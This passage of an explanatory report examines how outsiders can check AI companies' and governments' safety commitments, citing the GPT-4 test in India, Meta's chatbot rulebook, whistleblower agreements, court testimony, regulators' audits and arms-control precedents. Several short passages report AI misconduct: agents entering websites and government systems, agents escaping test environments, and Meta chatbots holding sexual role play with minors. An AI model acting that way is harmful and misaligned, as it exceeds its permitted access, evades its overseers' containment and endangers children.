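Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In its 2023 reply to the UK government's request for AI safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had used them on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald carried. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft began the tests without the board's approval.

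Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. Semafor had reported a 2023 Microsoft statement on its Indian tests that mentioned only "earlier models".

Kokotajlo was right about the model. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in court that Microsoft had deployed the model there before the board evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed to set strong precedents for when the technology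 became more powerful.

Microsoft's description of the board came out after the Indian test, so the test went against an internal process rather than an existing public promise. The description may be literally true, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 between the test and the public launch in March 2023. But it left out the exception, so a reader would have assumed that no customer used GPT-4 before the review.

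A careful checker in June 2024 would have had to call the evidence insufficient, because it consisted of a second-hand account and a denial. The sworn testimony came more than three years after the test, when OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4 several times.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The evidence about Meta is a document, so it depends less on anyone's memory. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, which defined the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's AI products. Global News, which carried the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, said the rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. The document lists approvals from legal, public policy and engineering staff, including Meta's chief ethicist.

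Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibit content that sexualises children, and acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. The company declined to share the revised document.

If Stone is right about the policies, two of Meta's documents contradicted each other, and a contractor who followed the rulebook was doing what the company had asked. An auditor who checked only whether contractors obeyed their instructions would have found nothing wrong. The people who approved the rules may not have read all 200 pages closely, although approval should mean that someone has. Wang and colleagues, who had no way of seeing these rules, had given Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety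 organisations.

The rulebook can't show how often chatbots behaved this way. Finding out would take conversation logs or tests using accounts registered to minors. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with teenagers, so the problem also occurred in practice.

Old warnings can help show what a company knew. After the Reuters report, Senator Edward Markey reminded Meta that he had warned it in 2023 about the dangers of chatbots for minors. In March 2024 a senior software engineer at Microsoft sent a board committee a letter headed *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), which criticised the company's approach to responsible AI and recommended changes. A company that has received such a letter can't later say that nobody had raised the concern, although the letter doesn't prove that the writer was right.

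### What keeps insiders quiet

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI, or both. OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, the practice appears to go back to 2017. While those terms applied, former employees' silence was almost no evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promises.

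Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After he said so publicly, Vox published the terms in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he hadn't known that the company could take back shares. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the clause.

OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's earned shares. It also dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from them, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. More than 500 people may have signed the old agreements, but AIWI counts only five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. The others may have had no reason to announce it. Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it had begun removing them and would not enforce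 the old ones.

Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply. Kokotajlo signed nothing when he left, but said he still had confidentiality obligations from when he joined. In June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that asked AI companies to set up anonymous reporting channels and not to retaliate against people who disclose risks. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

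The next month, OpenAI insiders complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted. US Senator Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many requests it had received from employees to disclose information to federal authorities. Employees who think they need the company's permission may well decide not to report anything.

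California's SB 53 now forbids some of these restrictions. Developers may not prevent or punish reports by covered safety staff about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53 itself. Staff can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company who manages them or can investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on any investigation.

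Journalists are not on the list of protected recipients, so this part of the law would not have protected Kahn's sources even if it had existed in 2024. The subject of their disclosures would also have been a problem, because underfunding a voluntary research pledge doesn't violate SB 53 and an employee would have trouble describing it as a specific danger.

There are no official figures yet on how employees use these protections. The Attorney General must publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports every year from January 1, 2027. A low number of reports will be difficult to interpret, because it could mean either that employees have few concerns or that they are afraid to report them.

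Company policies go further in some respects. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024 and expanded in January 2026, prohibits retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI's preliminary criticism is that the ban may not be legally binding and that the policy doesn't clearly separate investigations from the legal department, human resources and executives.

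According to AIWI, Anthropic had shared details of its reporting policy by January 2026 and committed to publishing it, but had not yet done so. It was the only company to receive full marks in the Future of Life Institute's index for stating that its agreements can't stop employees from reporting safety concerns. The marks were for making that statement, and outsiders still know little about how the reporting channel works. Anthropic told METR in 2025 that no employee had reported a breach related to sabotage, but how much that shows depends on whether staff felt safe reporting one.

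### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

A court can compel people to answer questions they would not answer for a journalist. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The trial in spring 2026 produced some evidence about safety reviews, including Campbell's account of the Indian test.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had told the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

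*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, describes a similar episode. In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Both episodes are mainly evidence that decision-makers couldn't rely on what they heard about reviews, and neither establishes that OpenAI released a dangerous model.

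Murati now runs a competing company, so her account calls for some caution. But according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes her account harder to dismiss as an attempt to discredit him. Another witness, the former director Shivon Zilis, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with it. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

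Musk's interest in the case went beyond safety, since he owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer suggested Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in control. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

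The court was deciding a dispute about OpenAI's turn to profit, not how safe its models were. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that the judge refused to let Musk's lawyer tell the jury that AI could kill everyone. Each side chose the witnesses and emails that helped its own case, so the record is a poor sample of how OpenAI handled safety reviews. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but a verdict on that dispute doesn't settle whether Murati's account was accurate.

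### Investigations and lawsuits

A regulator can demand safety records directly. On September 30, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, disclosed an investigation of the AI industry. The investigation followed incidents in which AI agents entered websites and government systems.

The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on October 14, according to Infobae. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), and an anonymous source described their contents to Axios. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* lists documents on incidents and safeguards, along with marketing and privacy material. Investigators could use these records to compare what a company told customers with what its staff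 knew at the time.

OpenAI said safety remained a priority and it would work constructively with the FTC. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that logs of the incidents show AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, a claim outsiders can't check without the logs.

| Who is acting | What they have done | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, then testimony from Anthropic executives | Incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | Investigation, with no charges by late October 2026 |
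| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | Sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 | Safety claims about ChatGPT, and children's data | Allegations before eight state courts |
| Texas | Sued OpenAI and Altman | Marketing of ChatGPT as safe and reliable | Allegations before a state court |
| European Commission | Reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test models | Agents that escaped test environments | Reported plans for formal investigations |

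The eight states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks. According to Mint, they want civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for different ages. Texas makes similar claims in a suit under its own consumer protection law, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. OpenAI answered that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and build more safeguards.

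A complaint contains only allegations, but if the case goes forward, the state can demand internal emails and test results, some of which may become public at trial. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note that each of the eight states sued in its own courts. OpenAI could therefore win in one state and still have to produce documents in another.

The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had questioned both companies about their testing. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the Commission may first have to establish that it has authority over them.

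### When a safety claim is deceptive

Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone believed the claim. State laws differ in detail, but many follow a similar approach.

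This test applies equally to advertisements, blog posts, system cards and interviews, since any of them can mislead a customer. A developer could leave a safeguard out of its statutory framework to avoid penalties under SB 53, but it could still face a deception claim if it falsely told customers on its website that the safeguard was running.

The claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers fits the test well, because parents may rely on it when deciding whether to let a child use the product. OpenAI's compute pledge is a poor fit because few people choose a chatbot for its maker's research budget. The pledge was also about the future, so a regulator would usually need evidence that OpenAI did not intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it. Microsoft's description of the joint safety board is also a difficult case, because the company wrote it for a government, not for customers.

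Vague claims are the hardest to challenge. OpenAI told the senators that it was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols", and courts often treat such language as puffery, meaning praise too general for a reasonable buyer to rely on. Deception law, like SB 53, therefore gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises.

The penalties also differ. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC can usually get only an order to stop, and it can seek civil penalties if the company violates that order. The eight states are seeking penalties straight away.

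### Whether punishing disclosure leads to silence

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed many of the incidents now under investigation. If regulators question only companies that admit to problems, other companies will learn not to disclose theirs. Anthropic has already told potential investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

The inquiry might also make outside reviews less informative. Infobae reports that it includes METR, which sees confidential material because companies choose to share it. A company may share less if it thinks a regulator could later obtain the reviewer's notes.

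Suppose admitting an incident costs a company $10 million in penalties and lost business, and hiding it costs $50 million if someone exposes it. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 20%. If stricter regulators raise the cost of admitting an incident to $30 million, that threshold rises to 60%. A company that put the chance of exposure at 40% would have admitted the incident before the change but would hide it afterwards.

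These figures are invented, but they suggest two ways regulators could be strict without discouraging honesty. They could protect insiders better, including contractors, so that hidden incidents are more likely to come out. They could also punish concealment much more severely than the incident itself. If hiding an incident cost a company $150 million after exposure, the threshold would fall back to 20%, even with the stricter treatment of companies that come forward.

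## Audits of governments' AI commitments in agencies, states and cities

The governments that investigate AI developers have also made promises about how they will use AI and enforce their own rules. Departments, city offices and regional authorities have to keep those promises. In one respect, these promises are easier to check than a company's, because many governments employ auditors with a legal right to see internal documents and question officials. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress, and New York's State Comptroller audits the state and its local governments. Both publish their findings, usually with the audited agency's reply.

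### Lists of what federal agencies use

American federal agencies have had to disclose their uses of AI since 2020, and a 2022 law required them to publish a list every year. Auditors need these lists to know which systems to check.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined civilian agencies' lists of their AI uses. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given comprehensive information about each one. The other 15 lists had gaps or errors. Some omitted whether a system was planned or already running, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and many were still open in mid-2024. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, had sent GAO a new list, but the auditors still found gaps in it.

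The lists have since grown quickly, though sources disagree on the rate. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the rise at 69%, which implies about 2,100 uses in 2024. The 2024 figures may differ because agencies added late entries after the first count.

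Part of the growth probably comes from better reporting. According to FedScoop, NASA listed 425 uses in 2025, an increase of about 2,260%. That implies about 18 the year before, so NASA alone accounts for more than a fifth of the government's increase on either count. NASA is unlikely to have adopted 400 AI systems in a year, and an agency's list can also grow because it reports more honestly.

### The April 2026 deadline

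In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered agencies to adopt minimum safety practices for "high-impact" AI, which OMB describes as AI that could have significant impacts when deployed. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it for harm, train the staff who use it and give people a way to appeal. If an agency can't reduce the risks adequately, it must stop using the system.

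Agencies had 365 days to document that they were following these practices. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* adds that an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, but the agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB.

The AI risk management deadline for federal agencies passed on April 3, 2026. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their updated lists.

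| What the agency did | Example | Evidence an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the practices as complete | Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses | The tests and assessments behind the entries |
| Withdrew the system | Veterans Affairs retired four uses or moved them back to development | Logs showing that staff had stopped using them |
| Reclassified the system | Energy changed two Microsoft Copilot tools from high-impact to not high-impact | The written reason, and whether staff now used the tools differently |
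| Waived a practice | Energy waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos | The published waiver |
| Gave no public update | Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | An updated list |

A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact system had the proper guardrails in place, but NASA's own list showed that the monitoring plan was still in progress and that nobody had completed an independent review. The State Department had two high-impact systems left, and its list included no appeal process for either.

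Reclassification deserves the closest look because a single judgement frees the agency from all the minimum practices. The Energy Department may have been right about Copilot, since an office assistant that drafts emails is very different from a tool that decides who gets a benefit. But it reclassified Copilot in the month of the deadline, which is a reason to ask for a written explanation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a little-known site's reconstruction of the 2025 data, counts 445 high-impact systems and another 110 that agencies first presumed were high-impact but then ruled were not. GAO could take a random sample of those 110 and reassess each case.

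A missing update is weaker evidence of noncompliance than one that reports missing safeguards. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, so it may have completed the safeguards without publishing them. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, since everyone knew the deadline was coming. The previous administration had also set similar requirements in March 2024, so agencies had had two years to prepare. Homeland Security's high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs, and the public could not check whether the app met the new requirements.

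### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of hiring software. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools to choose between candidates to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, but the city's law sets no minimum.

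For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. With some later help from the employers, the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

The study found no published audit for 95% of the 391 employers, but it doesn't show how many of them broke the law. The law applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether it does. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The 18 employers that published an audit would be half of those covered if the law applied to 36, but only a tenth if it applied to 180. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds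 no audit and can't tell whether the employer had a duty to publish one.

The published audits look suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit, because it could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

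The city keeps no central collection of audits, so they are hard to count. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 that employers had published by early November 2024 and reported extensive difficulty identifying and archiving them.

### Rechecking the companies the city had cleared

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies whose published bias audits had already been found by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and it had identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring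 law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The auditors reviewed the same 32 companies as the department, so the department could not easily dismiss the result by saying they had picked a worse group. Since both reviews also applied the same law, most of the difference probably comes from the reviewers.

The auditors checked things that a reviewer can often verify from documents. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt list the quality of the bias audit, the independence of whoever carried it out, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results publicly. These are easy to turn into indicators, such as "Does the published summary give a ratio for each racial group?"

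The state auditors also examined why the department had missed so much. It had a formal enforcement workbook but hadn't used it, and it hadn't consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law. These findings are more useful than the count of 17 because they suggest the department would make the same mistakes in any other case it handled that way.

Anyone copying the method should start from the enforcer's full list of cleared cases and draw a random sample if the list is long. The new reviewers shouldn't know what the enforcer decided. They should work from saved copies of the documents the enforcer saw, since a company can correct its website between the two reviews. They should discuss every disagreement with the enforcer before counting it as an error. Because a strict reviewer will find more problems than a lenient one, a third person should settle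 a sample of the disputes. Illinois could use the same method from 2028 to test the auditors that developers hire, by having a second team repeat part of an audit that the developer passed.

The 17 violations found in New York are only potential ones, and several could belong to one company, so the count doesn't show how many of the 32 companies the department wrongly cleared. All 32 had published an audit, which puts them among the more cooperative employers. The comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

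The auditors also tested the complaint process, which the department relied on to find violations. They called the city's 311 helpline and pretended to have a complaint about a hiring tool. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. The department had received very few complaints, but because most of the test calls didn't reach it, the low number is almost no evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants may also not complain because they don't know that software rejected them.

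The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not commit to finding out why complaints were so rare, looking for violations that nobody had complained about, or fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found.

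The city has similar trouble with its own AI. In 2023 the Comptroller examined how a sample of city agencies, including the police and the schools, governed their AI tools. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). It had written definitions and begun assessing risks, but it still had no complete list of its tools and relied on agencies to report them voluntarily. The city's technology office said its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. As with NASA, this could reflect better reporting, but the report may still omit many tools.

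### Britain's early access and its register

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. In April 2024 Politico reported that the institute set up to do the testing had not been able to test most leading models before release. The wording makes a breach hard to prove, because "priority" access could come after a model's release.

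Access has improved since then. In late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which they had access to before release. In 2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, though it couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

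Britain's problem in 2024 differed from New York's. The government had made a promise that depended on companies handing over their models, which no law required them to do, so more staff at the institute would not have helped. The institute could show how well the arrangement works now by publishing a list of the models it asked for, when it asked, and when each developer granted access. This list would also show refusals, which a list of completed tests leaves out.

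The UK government has a register of algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which public bodies describe tools that affect the public. In February 2024 it said that registration would become compulsory for central departments. That November, The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the announcement. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. An auditor could find unregistered tools by comparing the register with departments' software contracts, though this would miss tools that staff built themselves.

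### Europe's missing authorities

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce most of the rules on other AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. By August 2, 2025, each of the 27 member states had to name at least one authority to police the market and another to oversee the bodies that certify products. One week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (Pinto, 2025) found that not all states had formally done so. That September, 31 civil society organisations complained in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) about the delay.

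Progress since then has been slow. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that the Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries in March 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine states had designated both kinds of authority by June 17. Another 12 had made a proposal or designated one of the two, and six, including Austria, Belgium and Greece, had designated neither.

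A state that has not named its authorities by this deadline is clearly in breach. The reasons for missing it vary, and none of the governments of Germany, Poland and Spain appears to be ignoring the law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026, but both houses of parliament still had to pass it. Poland's lower house passed its bill on June 11. Spain had set up a supervisory agency in 2023, before the Act existed, but still counted as incomplete because it had not settled who would oversee the certifiers.

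The same Act also set a deadline for states to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights and would get access to documents about high-risk AI. All 27 have done so. These bodies mostly existed already, whereas the market authorities need new powers, often a new national law, and agreement on which ministry is in charge. This suggests that most governments will do what the Act asks when it is easy, and that the delay with market authorities comes from legislation.

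A designated authority may still lack the means to do its work. The Act requires each authority to have adequate money, staff and technical resources, but a checker who counts only designations would rate a state as fully compliant even if its authority had no inspectors. Budgets, numbers of specialists and completed inspections would be better measures.

### Provincial enforcement in China

China's central government writes detailed AI rules, and provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration do much of the enforcement. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. Since September 2025, online services have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden markers in its files.

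Most of the public evidence on enforcement comes from the authorities. In June 2025 the national regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. This shows that officials acted, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many products they inspected. Chinese cities' earlier underreporting of air pollution is another reason not to rely on local officials' accounts of their own success.

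Labels are a poor way to compare provinces, because the large platforms operate nationally and a missing label reflects the company more than the local regulator. A better way would be to take a random sample of AI apps from companies based in each province and look them up in the official public registers. An app's absence would not prove a violation, since some apps fall outside the rules, just as many New York employers say they fall outside Local Law 144.

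### Too few staff, unclear duties or unwillingness

Agencies often blame missed commitments on a lack of staff, which is frequently true but also easier to admit than unwillingness to do the work. The US Small Business Administration gave several explanations for publishing no list of its AI use cases until March 2026. Collins (2026), in *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*, reports that from 2021 to 2023 officials believed the agency had nothing to report, and that in 2024 the agency blamed missing documentation and staff turnover.

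Other records allow a partial check of both explanations. The agency had used machine learning to detect fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Its officials may have misunderstood what counted as AI, which would make this a case of unclear duties. The second explanation is weaker, because the agency had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024 and mainly had to complete the entries and publish them. Emails about why it held the list back would show whether officials were worried about errors or preferred not to disclose it.

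New York's hiring law also leaves duties unclear. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the city's department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows it. The department had found its 32 companies through published research, which suggests that it could at least review public documents without a complaint. A staff shortage less easily explains its reluctance to investigate the auditors' 17 leads, because the auditors had already done the searching. The shortage might still be the reason if each case needs weeks of legal work, which the department could show by publishing an estimate of the hours.

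The Pentagon, the best-documented case, set out 64 tasks in 2022 for making its use of AI responsible. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that GAO found 29 of them incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects can't represent the 378 uses the department had reported by February 2026.

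A staff shortage, disruption from the reorganisation and low priority are all plausible causes here. Seven empty posts are strong evidence of a shortage, but officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill them during the reorganisation, so the shortage is partly a choice. Personnel records could show whether the division had ever filled the posts. If people left during the reorganisation, the disruption may be temporary. If the posts had been empty since the department authorised them in 2023, that would suggest the work was a low priority.

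Duties were also unclear. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* report of October 14, 2026 describes a central office that writes the guidance, which each part of the military carries out with its own people and money. The principles come from a memo, which the GAO official in charge of the review distinguished from a formal instruction. A council meant to settle shared problems stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025, and had no charter setting out who did what or how often to meet. An auditor can test for this confusion by separately asking several offices who must monitor a particular system. The duty is unclear if they name different people, but if they all name the same person and that person has done nothing, the auditor should look for another cause.

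The evidence of unwillingness is mostly indirect. The department's January 2026 strategy puts speed first, and KJZZ notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has repeatedly dismissed earlier caution about AI. But the Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One of them calls for a council charter, which a few people could write in a week or two, whereas hiring seven specialists takes money and months. If the council still has no charter a year from now, a lack of staff won't be a convincing explanation.

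## Past cases in arms control and industry

GAO can question Pentagon officials because Congress gave it that power. One government has such power over another only if both agree to it. Even a regulator with full legal powers can be misled by a company that knows exactly what the official test involves. The Soviet Union, Iraq and Volkswagen all kept up false assurances for years under these conditions.

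### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975 that bans all offensive work with germs but has no routine inspections. It still ran a large weapons programme, partly in military laboratories and partly in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research. From 1987 the treaty's members exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, and the Soviet Union left the weapons work out of its own.

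In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Western newspapers reported the outbreak early the next year, and Soviet officials said people had eaten contaminated meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented this account in the United States, reporting 96 cases, 79 of them gastrointestinal, and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and three of his later co-authors took part in the discussions. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that they found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

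The cover story was plausible because part of it was true. Anthrax had killed livestock south of the city, and officials had burned uninspected meat at highway checkpoints.

The outside world learned about Biopreparat mainly from people who had worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991, American and British experts visited several sites, where their hosts denied any weapons work. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, left for the United States in 1992. That May, a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time, but he gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee later said he doubted the claim.

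Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers rebuilt the list of victims from other sources. They worked from a list of 68 dead that the government used to compensate families, notes from 42 autopsies, gravestones in a special part of the cemetery, and interviews with survivors and relatives.

They then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km south from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the edge of the city. Another three lived in the strip. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes there, starting on Monday, April 2. Airport records show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and seldom did so again that month. Animals died in six villages on the same line,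 up to 50 km away, and the earliest losses with a documented diagnosis date from April 5. The sheep in the official story had probably breathed in the same cloud as the people.

The map disproved the meat story, but it couldn't show what Compound 19 had been doing. Officers there said they had been working on a vaccine, which the treaty allows, and Meselson and colleagues left the question open. Insiders had to supply the evidence of a weapons programme. Alibekov told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He came from the civilian side of the programme, so he may have known this only second-hand. When PBS published his account, Western inspectors still had not entered the compound.

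### Iraq's declared and undeclared sites

Iraq promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material Iraq declared and found it in order. During the 1980s, Iraq also ran a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, the same complex where inspectors checked declared reactor fuel.

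A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Suppose a country declares 100 kilograms of uranium at three sites, and inspectors weigh it and find 100 kilograms. The declaration is correct, but if the country has an undeclared fourth site, the declaration is incomplete, and inspectors could weigh the uranium at the first three every week without finding out.

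Before 1991, the press speculated about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but there was no hard information, according to an article in the IAEA's bulletin. National governments held what little else was known. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution ordered it to declare its whole nuclear program. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* explains that the resolution also let a UN commission send inspectors to places Iraq had not declared.

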